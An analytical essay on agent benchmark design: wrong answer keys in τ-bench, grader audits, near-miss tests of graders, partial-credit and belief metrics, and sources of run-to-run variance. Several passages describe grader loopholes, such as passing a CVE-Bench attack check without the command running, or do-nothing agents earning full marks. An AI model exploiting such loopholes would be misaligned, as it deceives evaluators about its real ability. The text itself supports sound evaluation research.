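Zhu and colleagues also used the checklist to repair CVE-Bench, a benchmark that tests whether agents can exploit security flaws in web applications. In one type of attack, the agent makes a database pause by getting it to run a "SLEEP" command. The original grader only checked the database log for the word "SLEEP", so an agent could pass without the command running. This fault inflated measured performance by 32.5%.

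### τ-bench's airline tasks: faulty answer keys and changed rankings

An agent can also lose points for correct actions when the answer key is wrong. *SABER* (Cuadron, Yu and colleagues, 2025), a study from Amazon, reviewed each of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks and corrected the required actions in 24. The table groups those 24 tasks by the main fault in the original answer key.

| Fault in the answer key | Corrections | Example |
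|---|---|---|
| Wrong details | 7 | It charges for two bags that should be free |
| An action that the policy forbids or the customer has not yet chosen | 7 | It issues a $150 certificate for a delay, although the customer keeps the flight |
| Only one of several valid results | 5 | It requires a booking without checked bags, although three free bags would also be right |
| A missing action | 4 | It lists no action, although the customer wants to move several flights and pay by card |
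| Unnecessary steps | 1 | It includes searches and calculations unrelated to the request |

The certificate example causes errors in both directions. An agent that follows the policy fails, and one that gives away $150 passes.

Apart from the answer-key problems, the simulated customer's instructions lacked necessary detail in 31 of the 50 airline tasks and 53 of the 115 retail tasks. For example, some customers asked to pay with "the credit card" when they had two on file, and the grader accepted only one. The agent could ask which card to use, but the customer's instructions didn't specify one. Cuadron and colleagues estimate that the faults limited scores to about 70% on the airline tasks and 92% on the retail tasks.

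They released the corrected tasks as τ-Bench Verified. The table shows the percentage of tasks that three models solved before and after the corrections, averaged over three runs.

| Model | Airline, original | Airline, corrected | Retail, original | Retail, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (medium reasoning) | 45.3 | 78.9 | 77.1 | 81.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 51.3 | 72.1 | 73.3 | 82.3 |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking | 49.3 | 58.5 | 64.3 | 66.9 |

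On the airline tasks, GPT-5 moved from last place to first. Its lead of 6.8 points amounts to three or four of the 50 tasks, so neither ranking is certain. But its gain of 33.6 points is too large to be chance and much larger than Qwen's 9.2, so the faults evidently lowered some agents' scores more than others'. One likely reason is that an agent that follows the policy closely loses the most points when the answer key contradicts it.

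Fairer grading may not explain all of the gain. Cuadron and colleagues also expanded the customers' instructions, and a customer who states a preference clearly is easier to serve.

Some of the corrections are also debatable. In one task, the customer claims that someone already approved a cancellation by phone. The original answer key expects the agent to look up the reservation and leave it unchanged, while the corrected key expects it to cancel. An agent that declines to act on a claim it can't verify would now fail, although a real airline might prefer that behavior. A second reviewer who hadn't seen the first one's corrections could have identified such cases.

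Princeton University removed 24 faulty airline tasks instead of repairing them, leaving 26. Its *Benchmark* page for the cleaned set lists reasons such as wrong passenger details, answer keys that contradict the policy, ambiguous descriptions, and past dates that make the requested action impossible. The thirteen agents listed for the cleaned set scored between 32.1% and 83.1% and averaged 62.0%. The scores Princeton lists for all 50 tasks range from 21.3% to 58.8% and average 44.4%.

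If the same thirteen agents are in both lists, these averages imply a success rate of about 25% on the 24 excluded tasks:

(50 × 44.4 − 26 × 62.0) / 24 ≈ 25

Some of those successes were probably false passes, in which an agent happened to match an error in the answer key. The cleaned set also separates the agents better, widening the gap between the highest and lowest scores from 37.5 to 51 points.

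Removing tasks is quicker than repairing them, but the remaining tasks may be easier than the removed ones, so the rise in scores doesn't measure the effect of the faults. Cuadron and colleagues found 31 incomplete instructions, and at most 24 of those can be among the excluded tasks. So at least seven of the 26 tasks left in the cleaned set had instructions they considered incomplete.

Faulty tasks distort measures of consistency even more. One such measure is pass^5, the chance that an agent succeeds in all five of five attempts at a task. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) examined the logs of airline attempts and found that task errors and ambiguities had understated leading agents' pass^5 by nearly 50%. If the customer's vague answer about a credit card leads to the right card 60% of the time, an otherwise perfect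 agent passes all five attempts only about 8% of the time (0.6⁵).

Sierra included many of Amazon's corrections in the τ³-bench release of March 2026, along with others from Anthropic and the wider community. The corrected tasks leave little room for improvement. Keren and colleagues report that Gemini 3 Flash solved 82% to 94% of the tasks in a verified version of τ²-bench, depending on the domain. Faults in the older tasks had caused much of their apparent difficulty.

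### An audit of 496 graded attempts

*Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues, 2026) reports a July 2026 audit of how often graders' verdicts are wrong in practice, which correcting answer keys doesn't show. Three experts reviewed 496 attempts on four tool-use benchmarks. They read the request, the tool calls and their outputs, the changes to the environment and the final answer, which took about 11 minutes per attempt. Their verdict differed from the official one in 92 attempts (18.5%).

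| Benchmark | Grading method | Attempts | Disagreements | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench Retail | Database comparison and checks of messages | 112 | 11 | 9.8% |
| MCP-Atlas | Model judge with a list of expected claims | 89 | 12 | 13.5% |
| BFCL v4 | Comparison of function calls and simulator state | 200 | 40 | 20.0% |
| LiveMCPBench | Model judge | 95 | 29 | 30.5% |

The 18.5% is an average weighted toward BFCL, which supplied 200 of the attempts, so it is a poor guide to the rate on any particular benchmark. Allowing for chance, the true rate could be from 6% to 17% for τ²-bench and from 22% to 40% for LiveMCPBench. These ranges don't overlap, so the difference between the two benchmarks is real for the agents tested.

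Neither grading by program nor grading by model was consistently better. BFCL's program compares the whole state of a simulator, and it marked attempts as failed because of differences in punctuation or in fields unrelated to the request. LiveMCPBench's judge model first writes its own criteria for each task, so the standard can change between runs, and its scores vary widely when the same setup is run again.

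In the audit's main example of a false fail, a customer asked the agent to cancel two flight reservations and report the total cost of the other upcoming flights. Two reservations remained, costing $402 and $306, so the agent answered $708. The database was correct, and the agent had made all five expected tool calls. But the grader failed the attempt because the answer did not contain "1628", a total that included reservations the customer was canceling.

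The text search worked as intended here, but the expected total it searched for was wrong. Accepting other formats, such as "$1,628.00", wouldn't have helped. The designer could have prevented the error by computing the expected total from the final database instead of typing it in.

In one false pass, a customer wanted to return two orders, and the agent transferred the customer to a human without calling the return tool. The attempt passed because the expected result was an unchanged database.

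Vaghasiya and colleagues blame the grader for rewarding inaction, but the expected database is unchanged, which suggests that whoever wrote the answer key thought no return was due. Cuadron and colleagues removed returns from two retail answer keys in which the agent transfers the customer to a human, because they thought the agent should take no irreversible action at that point. Experts could reasonably disagree about such cases.

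The experts judged whether the agent had achieved the customer's objective. That is a poor criterion for customer service because the right response is sometimes to refuse. Reviewers should be given the shop's policy and judge the agent against it.

The audit also mislabels its flight example as τ²-bench Retail. The example is clearly an airline task, and one of its reservation numbers, XEHM4B, also appears in Cuadron and colleagues' list of airline corrections. Because the audit published only a few examples, this error is a reason to check the underlying attempts before relying on the exact rates.

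The audit also covers only one model per benchmark: Kimi K2.6 on τ²-bench and MiniMax M2.7 on the other three. This matters because a grader can be harder on some agents than on others. If an agent truly succeeds in a share s of attempts, and the grader passes a share a of its failures and fails a share b of its successes, the reported score is

s(1 − b) + (1 − s)a

Suppose two agents actually succeed in 80% and 60% of attempts, and for both of them the grader passes 10% of failed attempts (a) and fails 20% of successful ones (b). Their reported scores are 66% and 52%, so the gap shrinks from 20 points to 14 but the order is right. If the better agent often takes valid routes that the grader doesn't recognize, raising its b to 40%, its score falls to 50% and it ranks below the weaker agent. An audit of only one agent can't show that b differs between agents.

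Errors in opposite directions also partly cancel out. Eight of the 11 errors on τ²-bench were false fails and three were false passes, so the reported score was too low by only five attempts, or 4.5 points. Two agents with the same score could still have succeeded on different tasks.

Vaghasiya and colleagues propose an alternative benchmark, Tool-Veritas. Its verdicts agreed with the experts' in 401 of 420 attempts (95.5%). Those attempts used different tasks and mostly different models from the audit, and the researchers present them as evidence for the grader's design rather than as a controlled comparison.

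### Testing the grader before testing agents

An audit finds errors after agents have taken the test, but a designer can find many of them earlier by giving the grader attempts whose correct verdict is already known. Zhang and colleagues did this in *Veritas* (November 2026), which is unrelated to Tool-Veritas. If a benchmark supplies a reference solution as a list of actions, a program can derive the other test attempts from it.

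| Test attempt | In the refund tasks | Correct verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Reference solution | Open the log, then refund $80 | Pass |
| Do nothing | End without a reply | Fail |
| Near-miss with a missing step | Open the log and promise a refund, but don't pay it | Fail |
| Near-miss with a wrong value | Open the log, then refund $79 | Fail |
| Harmless variation | Open the log twice, then refund $80 | Pass |

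A grader that looks for "refund" in the agent's last message would accept a run with a missing payment, while one that compares the full list of tool calls would reject a run with a harmless variation in those calls.

The test attempts need checking too. Zhang and colleagues require the grader to accept the reference solution, and to accept some attempts and reject others. They also delete the grader's checks one at a time. If deleting a check changes no verdict, the attempts don't test that check. A person reviews every unexpected verdict to decide whether the grader or the test attempt is at fault, and they run everything three times to check that the verdicts are stable.

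They tested the graders of 146 airline and banking tasks from τ²-bench:

- In 89 tasks, the grader gave the correct verdict on every test attempt.
- In 33 tasks, it rejected doing nothing but accepted at least one near-miss. On average, it caught 53% of the near-misses in these tasks.
- In 24 tasks, all of them airline tasks, doing nothing passed the database comparison. In 23 of those, the grader checked nothing else, so an agent that did nothing got full marks.

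The banking tasks first appeared in the March 2026 release, so these tests used the version with the corrected airline tasks. The do-nothing problem therefore remained after more than a year of audits and corrections. Better answer keys can't fix it, because an unchanged database is the right answer in these tasks.

The 33 tasks may be less worrying than they look. When the grade includes the database comparison, a near-miss can pass only if it leaves the same database as the reference solution. Many of the near-misses that passed were therefore probably missing a lookup rather than a step that changes the database, such as a payment. Whether a missing lookup should fail depends on what the benchmark measures. If it tests whether the agent looks for hidden evidence before acting, an agent that skips the lookup should fail even when it guesses correctly.

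Zhang and colleagues found faults in the programs that grade four other benchmarks as well.

| Benchmark | What the grader checks | Tasks with a confirmed fault |
|---|---|---|
| Agents' Last Exam | The agent's output, with a separate program for each task | 27 of 82 |
| DeepSWE | The agent's code, with handwritten tests | 36 of 106 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | The files the agent leaves behind | 6 of 33 |
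| TB-Science 0.1 | The files the agent leaves behind | 3 of 39 |

The paper's summary lists 66 and 70 tasks for the last two benchmarks, but those totals include tasks the researchers couldn't test, mostly because the reference solution didn't pass in their setup. Dividing by those totals would make the graders look better than the evidence supports.

For Agents' Last Exam, the true number is probably higher than 27. A language model read the graders' code and suggested faults, and a second model tried to refute them. The researchers then ran the code to test 70 of the suggested faults that the second model hadn't refuted. They confirmed 36 and refuted only two, but 31 were inconclusive because the reference solution didn't get full marks.

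The DeepSWE figure could be too high. The researchers removed one block of changes at a time from the reference code, and in 36 tasks at least one incomplete version still passed. When they removed single lines instead, an incomplete version passed in 50 tasks, but in at least 18 of those the missing line was only a comment or documentation. Some of the missing blocks may have been just as unimportant.

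A person has to review the near-misses that a grader accepts, because some of them are correct. Researchers damaged or shortened Terminal-Bench's reference solutions in 133 ways, and the official tests accepted 44 of the results. The review found that 34 of the 44 still met every requirement of the task, so only ten were false passes. Without the review, the count of false passes would have been more than four times the true number.

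Designers can't anticipate every attempt this way. Most of the test attempts came from reference solutions, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that real agents' attempts may be harder to judge. A grader that passes all these tests can still reject a correct route that looks nothing like the reference, so designers should also read a sample of real attempts, as Kirgis and colleagues recommend. They cite a case where overly strict limits on acceptable answers in CORE-Bench led to a 17% underestimate of Claude Opus 4.5's performance.

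*Veritas* is mainly about having a model write graders without seeing the reference solution. The results suggest that such graders aren't ready to replace carefully tested ones. On τ²-bench, the best system using GLM-5.2 had an agreement score of 0.79 with the official verdicts, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. On Terminal-Bench, its graders accepted only 45% of the reference solutions. The generated graders mostly erred by being too strict, and the official ones by being too lenient. A designer could use a generated grader as a second opinion and investigate the attempts where it disagrees with the benchmark's own grader.

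### What a model judge should be allowed to decide

Both *Veritas* and Tool-Veritas give priority to the final state. In Tool-Veritas, a program first checks facts, such as whether a file exists or a record has changed. A model judge then scores only what the program can't check reliably, including communication quality and policy adherence, and it can't overturn a failed fact check.

The argument for this rule is that words are the easiest evidence to fake and that model judges, as Advani found, often accept false claims of success. A banking task in *Veritas* shows the same weakness in a program that reads the conversation. The agent must verify a customer's identity, which leaves a record in the database. In a near-miss, the researchers removed the call that creates the record but kept the messages in which the customer gives her date of birth. One generated grader accepted those messages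 as proof of verification and passed the attempt, while another required the record and correctly failed it.

The argument against the rule is that it makes the state check's mistakes final. All 19 of Tool-Veritas's disagreements with the experts were false fails, and the judge could not correct them. The rule depends on the designer's list of acceptable states, which can easily be incomplete. The five airline answer keys, for example, each allowed only one of several valid results.

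Facts and language are also hard to separate, because databases contain text. In the family-dinner task from MultiVerse, a program can confirm that the agent sent one reply in the right email thread, but not that the reply asks for the right change. Yang and colleagues have a model judge compare the agent's changes to the database with those of a reference solution. The judge may accept valid alternatives and also looks for inappropriate changes elsewhere. It gives three verdicts, and the majority counts. The benchmark's judges agreed with human reviewers in 92% to 100% of the cases checked.

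This design gives the judge more information than Tool-Veritas does. An attempt has to pass every applicable check, so the judge can overturn the program's passes but not its fails. The design therefore addresses false passes better than false fails.

The agreement rates suggest that a model judge can help check the state as well as the conversation, provided it is given a record of what changed and not only the agent's account. If the judge passes an attempt that failed the state check, a person should review the attempt before the result is overturned, given how often MCP-Atlas's judge gave conflicting verdicts. In the flight example, a judge given the request and the remaining reservations could have flagged $708 as correct, and a reviewer could then have corrected the answer key for every agent.

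At 11 minutes per attempt, reviewing 500 attempts takes about 92 hours. If the judge and the program disagree on 15% of them, reviewing only those takes about 14 hours. The reviewers should also check a random sample of the attempts where the two agree, because both can wrongly pass an empty reply to an impossible request.

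## Measuring more than pass or fail

Suppose two agents refuse the refund for the coffee grinder although the parcel came back. Agent A read the carrier's status, "delivered", and never opened the order log. Agent B opened the log, read "returned to warehouse, label unreadable", and refused anyway. Both fail the final-state check, so they count the same in the pass rate. But a reminder to open the log, which might have helped agent A, could not have helped agent B because it had already read the log.

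To tell such failures apart, a designer has to measure several things separately.

| Question | In the refund tasks | Possible measure |
|---|---|---|
| Did it look? | Opened a log | Share of tasks with at least one relevant lookup |
| Did it find the fact? | Opened the right log and got the decisive line | Share of tasks in which the line appeared in an observation |
| Did it update? | Concluded that the parcel came back | Stated probability compared with the correct one |
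| Did it act on what it knew? | Paid after reaching that conclusion | Share of decisions that fit the stated belief |
| At what cost? | Used three lookups where one was enough | Lookups compared with those of a reference policy |

MIRAGE covers part of this list by scoring investigation, reasoning and decisions separately. Earlier benchmarks went beyond pass or fail by giving credit for intermediate steps.

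### Milestones, forbidden events and progress rates

Lu, Holleis and colleagues (2024), in *ToolSandbox*, score attempts with *milestones*, which are events that must happen, and *minefields*, which are events that must not. In one of their 1,032 scenarios, a user wants to send a text message while the phone's cellular service is off. There are four milestones:

1. The service setting changes to "on".
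2. The agent searches the contacts for the right person, before or after milestone 1.
3. The agent calls the send tool, after milestones 1 and 2.
4. The message database contains the right number and roughly the right text.

A program matches milestones to turns in the conversation, keeping the required order, and picks the match with the highest average similarity. An agent that turns on the service, finds the contact and then stops gets (1 + 1 + 0 + 0)/4 = 0.5. Any minefield event reduces the whole score to zero. In one scenario, the agent cannot find out the current time, so it gets zero if it invents a time and calculates with it. In the refund tasks, paying before opening the log could be a minefield, so that a lucky guess would score zero.

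Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentBoard*, use a *progress rate*. For most tasks, they divide the goal into K subgoals, and the rate after step t is the largest share of them that any state so far has satisfied:

rₜ = max over i ≤ t of (1/K) × Σₖ f(sᵢ, gₖ)

Here f is 1 if state sᵢ satisfies subgoal gₖ and 0 otherwise. To put a clean egg in the microwave, an agent has to open the fridge, take the egg, wash it and put it in. If the agent runs out of steps after taking the egg, its progress rate is 2/4 = 0.5.

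Measuring progress helps to compare agents that almost never succeed. Mistral-7b and Llama2-13b completed only 3.9% and 2.1% of tasks, but their progress rates were 24.6% and 18.9%. Ma and colleagues conclude that progress distinguishes models better than success does, but this isn't true of all their tasks. In the online shop WebShop, GPT-4 succeeded more than three times as often as Lemur-70b (39.0% versus 11.6%), but their progress rates were close (76.5% versus 71.8%).

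Agents can also rank differently on progress and success. CodeLlama-34b made more progress than CodeLlama-13b but had a lower success rate, partly because it often left out the final "finish" command in tool tasks. Ma and colleagues consider it an advantage that the progress rate is less sensitive to this kind of mistake, though a user who needs a finished result would probably disagree.

Turning partial credit back into a pass rate can also count unfinished tasks as successes. *Rethinking the Role of Tool Graph Memory in Multi-Turn Tool Use* (2026) follows earlier work in counting a ToolSandbox scenario as a success if its score exceeds 0.55. If a scenario had four equally weighted milestones, an agent that finds the order, opens the log and promises a refund but never issues it would score 0.75 and pass.

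### Keeping early mistakes out of later scores

An agent that never opens the log will probably also decide wrongly, so a benchmark that adds up scores for both steps penalizes one mistake twice. In *Explore, Map, Remember, Decide* (2026), an agent explores rooms and writes a map, and the grader avoids the double penalty by comparing the map only with the objects the agent saw.

FD-Bench, the fire-escape benchmark, instead gives every model the correct answers to earlier stages. Zhu and colleagues first ask the model which things in the room are changing and by what rule. They then supply the rule and ask for the next three or six states. Finally, they supply the correct predictions and ask for a route. A model that misunderstood the fire can still show that it can plan. But because the model is prompted at each stage, the benchmark doesn't measure whether it would carry out these stages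 unprompted.

Designers also have to decide what counts as inspecting information. *Clearing the Fog* (2026) counts a product in search results as "exposed" and treats it as inspected only after the agent opens its page. Similarly, an order number in a list doesn't show that the agent read the log.

### Measuring exploration errors from moves alone

Milestones require someone to write down the right steps for every task. *Exploration and Exploitation Errors Are Measurable for Language Model Agents* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) measures errors using only the agent's moves, without a reference route or the model's reasoning. *Exploration* means visiting new places, and *exploitation* means using what the agent has already found.

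The agent moves around a grid and sees only its own cell and the directions open to it. Some cells contain tasks, which may require other tasks to be complete first. The tasks have random names such as "D7UX", so the agent can't infer their order from general knowledge. It has to complete a goal task, and its total number of moves is limited to three times the number of open cells on the map.

At each step, a program works out which cells are worth heading for. A task is "ready" if the agent has found it and met its requirements but still has to return to it.

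| Situation | Worthwhile destinations | A wasted move counts as |
|---|---|---|
| No task is ready | Unvisited cells | Exploration error |
| The goal is ready | The goal | Exploitation error |
| Other tasks are ready, and no unvisited cells remain | Those tasks | Exploitation error |
| Other tasks are ready, and unvisited cells remain | Both | Both |

A move is an error if it doesn't bring the agent closer to any of these destinations. When there are several, this rule misses an agent pacing back and forth, because each step brings it closer to one of them. The program keeps a *stale score*, which resets when the agent enters a new cell or completes a task. The score adds up the loops the agent has closed, every visit after the second to the same cell, and every crossing after the second between the same two cells. When there are several destinations, a move that raises this score is also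 an error.

Suppose cells A, B and C are in a row and the agent has already visited them all. Walking A, B, C, B, A is not an error, because the agent may have had a reason to check that branch once. Returning to B is an error, because the third visit to B and the third crossing between A and B raise the stale score from 0 to 2. Continuing to C raises it to 3, which is a second error.

Park and colleagues tested 13 models. The logarithm of the exploration error accounted for 94.7% of the variation in success rates between models, while the logarithm of the exploitation error accounted for 0.6%. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both reached the goal every time, but in the second half of its attempts, Gemini kept visiting new cells, while Claude tended to go straight to places it knew.

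The strong link with exploration is partly built in, because an agent can't reach the goal without finding the tasks that lead to it. Failing may also affect how an agent explores, since an agent that is stuck keeps wandering until its moves run out.

Park and colleagues changed the harness to give the agent a summary of visited cells, unvisited neighbors and ready tasks, all of which it had already seen. GPT-4.1's success rate rose from 63.0% to 92.6%, and its exploration error fell from 0.297 to 0.053. Many of its errors without the summary therefore probably came from losing track of where it had been, not from a tendency to avoid exploring.

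The method needs a map where a program can measure distances. A shop's database has no such map, but a designer can still count lookups that return nothing new.

### Scoring beliefs with the Brier score

An agent's lookups don't show whether it understood what it read. A designer can ask the agent for the probability that the parcel came back and grade the answer with the *Brier score*, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome. The outcome is 1 if the parcel came back and 0 if it arrived. Lower scores are better.

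After reading only "delivered", an agent should assign a probability of 0.24 to the parcel having come back. If it reports 0.24, its score is (0.24 − 1)² = 0.578 when the parcel came back and 0.24² = 0.058 when it arrived. The table shows the average score over many such parcels, and the average absolute difference for comparison.

| Stated probability | Average Brier score | Average absolute difference |
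|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.240 | 0.240 |
| 0.05 | 0.218 | 0.266 |
| 0.24 | 0.182 | 0.365 |
| 0.50 | 0.250 | 0.500 |

Statisticians call a scoring rule *proper* if honest reporting gives the best expected score. The Brier score is proper, but the absolute difference between the stated probability and the outcome is not, because an agent can improve its expected score by overstating its certainty.

Even the correct belief scores 0.182 here, because the status word leaves doubt. If the designer can compute the correct belief, the squared distance from it is more informative. For an agent that says 0.05, that distance is (0.05 − 0.24)² = 0.036, whatever happened to the parcel. For agent B, which read the log, the correct belief is 1. If it said 0.95 and still refused, it failed to act on its belief, but if it said 0.30, it failed to update on the log.

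Asking an agent for a belief can change what it does next. The question "How likely is it that the parcel came back?" could prompt agent A to open the log, because it suggests that the parcel might have come back. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) discusses evidence that models may use what they know about another person's beliefs only when a prompt explicitly asks about them. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) note that asking people for their beliefs can also affect their later actions, so they ask a model for its belief and its decision in separate contexts. If an agent is in the middle of a task, the designer can copy the context, ask for the belief in the copy and let the original continue.

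The copy's answer may not reflect what drives the original's decision. Yamin and colleagues test this by predicting the true state from the stated probability, then checking whether adding the model's action improves the prediction. If it does, the action contains information that the stated probability left out. They found such gaps in medical diagnosis tasks, though they were small for the strongest models.

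An inaccurate grader can make agents seem to act against their stated decisions much more often than they do. In *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (2026), two models appeared to contradict their own conclusions in 26.4% and 22.0% of cases when a program searched their free text for those conclusions. The rates fell to 0.7% and 1.8% when the models stated their decision after an explicit tag. The program had often picked out an option that the model mentioned and then rejected.

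### Models that represent a better action but don't choose it

Some researchers look for beliefs inside the network instead of asking the model what it believes. *Represented but Not Used* (Luo, Pan and colleagues, 2026) studied three open models in WebShop and in a 5 × 5 grid where the agent sees only adjacent cells. The researchers trained a *probe*, a simple linear formula that estimates the value of each action from the model's internal activations. The table shows how often the probe and the model disagreed about the best action and one of them was right.

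| | Probe right, model wrong | Model right, probe wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Grid | 34.2% to 58.3% | 0.1% to 1.8% |
| WebShop | 39.8% to 43.9% | 8.3% to 12.7% |

So information about the better move was often present when the model chose a worse one. But the researchers trained the probe on correct answers, so it might have learned to compute the best move from the model's representation of the map, even if the model never compared the moves itself.

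Luo and colleagues therefore also shifted the activations during the task along directions associated with differences in value. This raised Qwen2.5-7B's success rate in the grid from 14% to 30%, and Qwen2.5-32B's average reward in WebShop from 0.358 to 0.452. These gains show that the information in the activations can improve decisions. They are weaker evidence that the models had formed a preference and ignored it, because the trained probe chose which action to favor.

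Such gaps don't always appear. In *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026), models' stated beliefs agreed well with the experiments they chose. Probes also require access to a model's activations, which most developers of leading models don't provide.

### How the reference policy changes the verdict

*Regret* is the reward an agent loses compared with a reference policy. Agent A refused after reading "delivered", which is right with probability 0.76. Suppose opening the log would have reduced its reward by 0.10.

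| Reference from that point on | Expected reward | Agent A's expected regret |
|---|---|---|
| Know where the parcel is | 1.00 | 0.24 |
| Open the log, then decide | 0.90 | 0.14 |
| Make the best decision without the log | 0.76 | 0 |
| Always pay | 0.24 | −0.52 |

Agent A did badly, perfectly or very well, depending on the reference its result is compared with. Measured against the best decision given what each agent had read, agent B's refusal has a regret of 1 and agent A's regret is 0. *Disentangling Exploration of Large Language Models by Optimal Exploitation* (2025) uses this kind of comparison to split missing reward into the part lost to poor exploration and the part lost to poor use of what the agent found.

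Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, make a similar split for a model navigating a grid. They estimate the model's beliefs with probes and its preferences from its actions. For grid positions the probes had not seen in training, reasoning before acting reduced regret relative to the best action under the true state by only 4% (from 0.700 to 0.670). It reduced regret relative to the best action under the estimated belief by 37% (from 0.316 to 0.199).

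Both figures depend on rough estimates. Before reasoning, the model of preferences predicted only 29.2% of actions in held-out states, compared with 25% for random guessing among four actions. The location probe also became much less accurate after reasoning, so some of the apparent uncertainty may come from the probe.

A business simulation shows what a carefully chosen reference can add. In the benchmark of Deb and Krishnan (2026), in *STOCKTAKE*, an agent orders stock for an importer for 26 weeks while hidden problems such as port congestion come and go. Each week, it must write down its reasons before ordering. Deb and Krishnan compare its costs with those of two policies. One ignores all warning signs and always orders up to a fixed level. The other sees what the agent sees and updates its beliefs with Bayes' rule. The skill score is

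(cost of ignoring signs − agent's cost) / (cost of ignoring signs − cost of the Bayesian policy)

In one run, ignoring the signs cost $9,101 and the Bayesian policy cost $6,932 on average, a difference of $2,169. Claude Sonnet 5 spent $8,539, which was $562 less than ignoring the signs and $1,607 more than the Bayesian policy. Its skill was therefore 562/2,169 = 0.26.

| Model | Hidden problems named | Average skill |
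|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 88% | 0.62 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88% | 0.49 |
| Grok 4.5 | 87% | −0.13 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84% | −0.23 |

All four models identified most problems, usually within a week, but two did worse than a policy that ignored the signs of a problem. Deb and Krishnan conclude that the models fail mainly in how they act. In one run, DeepSeek correctly identified a two-week canal closure, then ordered 80 more units, although demand was about 20 a week and 117 units were already on the way.

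The evidence is suggestive, but an agent can name a problem and still have a wrong belief about it. Claude Sonnet 5 noticed that the port was congested and still counted the goods stuck behind it as available stock, which looks like a mistaken belief about when they would arrive. The Bayesian policy also knows the exact probabilities, while the agents get only a description in words. The detection rate doesn't penalize false alarms, so an agent that named all six possible problems every week would score 100%. Asking agents for probabilities and scoring those would penalize false alarms.

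### Weaknesses of finer scores, and how to check for them

Like a required-action check, a milestone can penalize a valid route that the designer missed. The milestone in the refund tasks should therefore be that the decisive fact appeared in any observation, not only one from the order log. In ToolSandbox, one expert wrote the scenarios and another played the agent to test the milestones. Ma and colleagues instead edited about 5% of their problems so that only one sequence of subgoals remained, which makes scoring fairer but removes any real choice of route. Once agents have run, the designer should read every attempt that reached the right final state but missed a milestone, to see whether it was a lucky guess or a valid route that the designer missed.

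When a benchmark combines several scores, the ranking can depend on their weights. ToolSandbox has tasks that need several tools, and tasks that are impossible because a tool is missing. The table combines published scores for these two groups of tasks with different weights.

| Model | 80% several tools, 20% impossible | 50% each | 20% several tools, 80% impossible |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | **72.5** | 61.1 | 49.6 |
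| Claude 3 Opus | 67.5 | **63.7** | 59.8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 55.1 | 63.0 | **70.9** |
| Mistral 7B | 23.0 | 43.2 | 63.3 |

Each set of weights puts a different model first. With the last set, Mistral 7B beats GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, although it often mistook requests to use tools for requests to write code. It rarely called the tools, and Lu and colleagues recognize its good score on impossible tasks as a side effect of this. Designers should report the separate scores and claim that one agent is better only if the order holds for every reasonable set of weights. Running an agent that does nothing would also show which scores reward inaction.

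Scores for exploration can reward unnecessary searching. *IntentNav* (2026), a study of agents that search buildings for objects, notes that covering more of a building isn't always better if an agent succeeds early. *MNIST-PRO* (2026), in which agents see only part of an image at a time, reports how often they revisit parts they have already seen. In one setting, GPT-5.6 Terra made 61.4 moves on average, and 46.1% of them were revisits.

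If every agent uses its whole budget, a benchmark needs to measure how each agent divides it, as well as count lookups. *Explore or Confirm?* (Karim and Keon, 2026) gave five models a fixed number of noisy measurements in a simulated laboratory, and three of them used most of their measurements to retest candidates they had already measured. A list of untried candidates reduced the retesting, and with real protein data it helped two of the models choose much better. To detect such waste, a designer can compare how an agent and a sensible reference policy divide the same budget. In the refund tasks, this means reporting how often agents open the log when the status word leaves doubt, and separately how often they open it when the status word is clear.

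Finally, the separate scores may be too noisy to compare. Suppose one agent opens the log in 30 of 50 tasks and decides correctly in 24 of those (80%), while another opens it in 20 and decides correctly in 14 (70%). The 95% confidence intervals are 63% to 91% for the first agent and 48% to 85% for the second.

The two agents may also have opened the log in tasks of different difficulty, and adding more tasks of the same kind wouldn't correct this. In STOCKTAKE, for example, all four models ran out of stock more often in weeks when they had correctly named a hidden problem than in weeks when they had missed one, probably because severe problems are easier to notice. In the refund tasks, the designer can avoid this mismatch in difficulty by also comparing the agents on all 50 tasks with the log's text included in the first message.

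## Repeating runs and making results reproducible

An agent run twice on the same 50 refund tasks will usually get two different scores, even if the model and grader haven't changed. For example, it may open the log for one parcel in the first run and skip it in the second. Before comparing two agents, the designer needs to know how large these differences are and which ones better engineering can remove.

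### Six sources of variation

Variation can enter at any stage of an attempt, from the choice of a single word to the final verdict.

| Source | In the refund tasks | What a designer can fix | What only averaging can handle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model sampling | The model picks its next word at random from the likely ones and sometimes skips the log | Temperature and, for some models, a seed | The words it picks in each run |
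| Inference hardware | Servers round numbers differently depending on load, which can tip a close choice between two words | Hardware and software, if the designer runs the model | Rounding on a provider's servers |
| Harness | A new version summarizes long conversations and drops an order number | Version, prompts, limits and retry rules | Timeouts when a provider is slow |
| Environment | A delivery happens before the agent pays in one run and after it in another | Saved starting state, seeds, virtual clock | Live websites and busy machines |
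| Simulated user | The customer mentions the neighbor unprompted in one run only | Model version and prompt, or a script | The customer model's wording and slips |
| Grader | A model judge changes its verdict on the same attempt | A program, or a fixed judge with fixed criteria | The judge's remaining changes of verdict |

Freezing the versions of the model, harness and judge stops scores from drifting over the months, but two runs on the same afternoon can still differ. Setting a seed reduces that difference by making a program repeat the same random choices. Wang and colleagues use seeds and a virtual clock in ContractBench, so almost all the remaining variation comes from the agent.

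Fixing the random seed makes a run repeatable, but the result can still depend on luck. If the only version of a task puts the decisive record on the first page of search results, an agent that never opens the second page passes every time. Running each task with several seeds would expose this. Each event should also have its own seed. If all events share one stream of random numbers, a single extra lookup can change every later event, so two agents that started with the same seed end up facing different conditions.

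The machine that runs the environment can affect benchmark scores, which is easy to overlook. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* describes a test on Terminal-Bench 2.0, which recommends how much memory and processing power to give each task. Anthropic ran the same model in the same harness under six resource settings. When the system stopped any task that exceeded the recommendation even briefly, 5.8% of attempts ended in infrastructure errors. With no limit, 0.5% did, and the success rate was six points higher.

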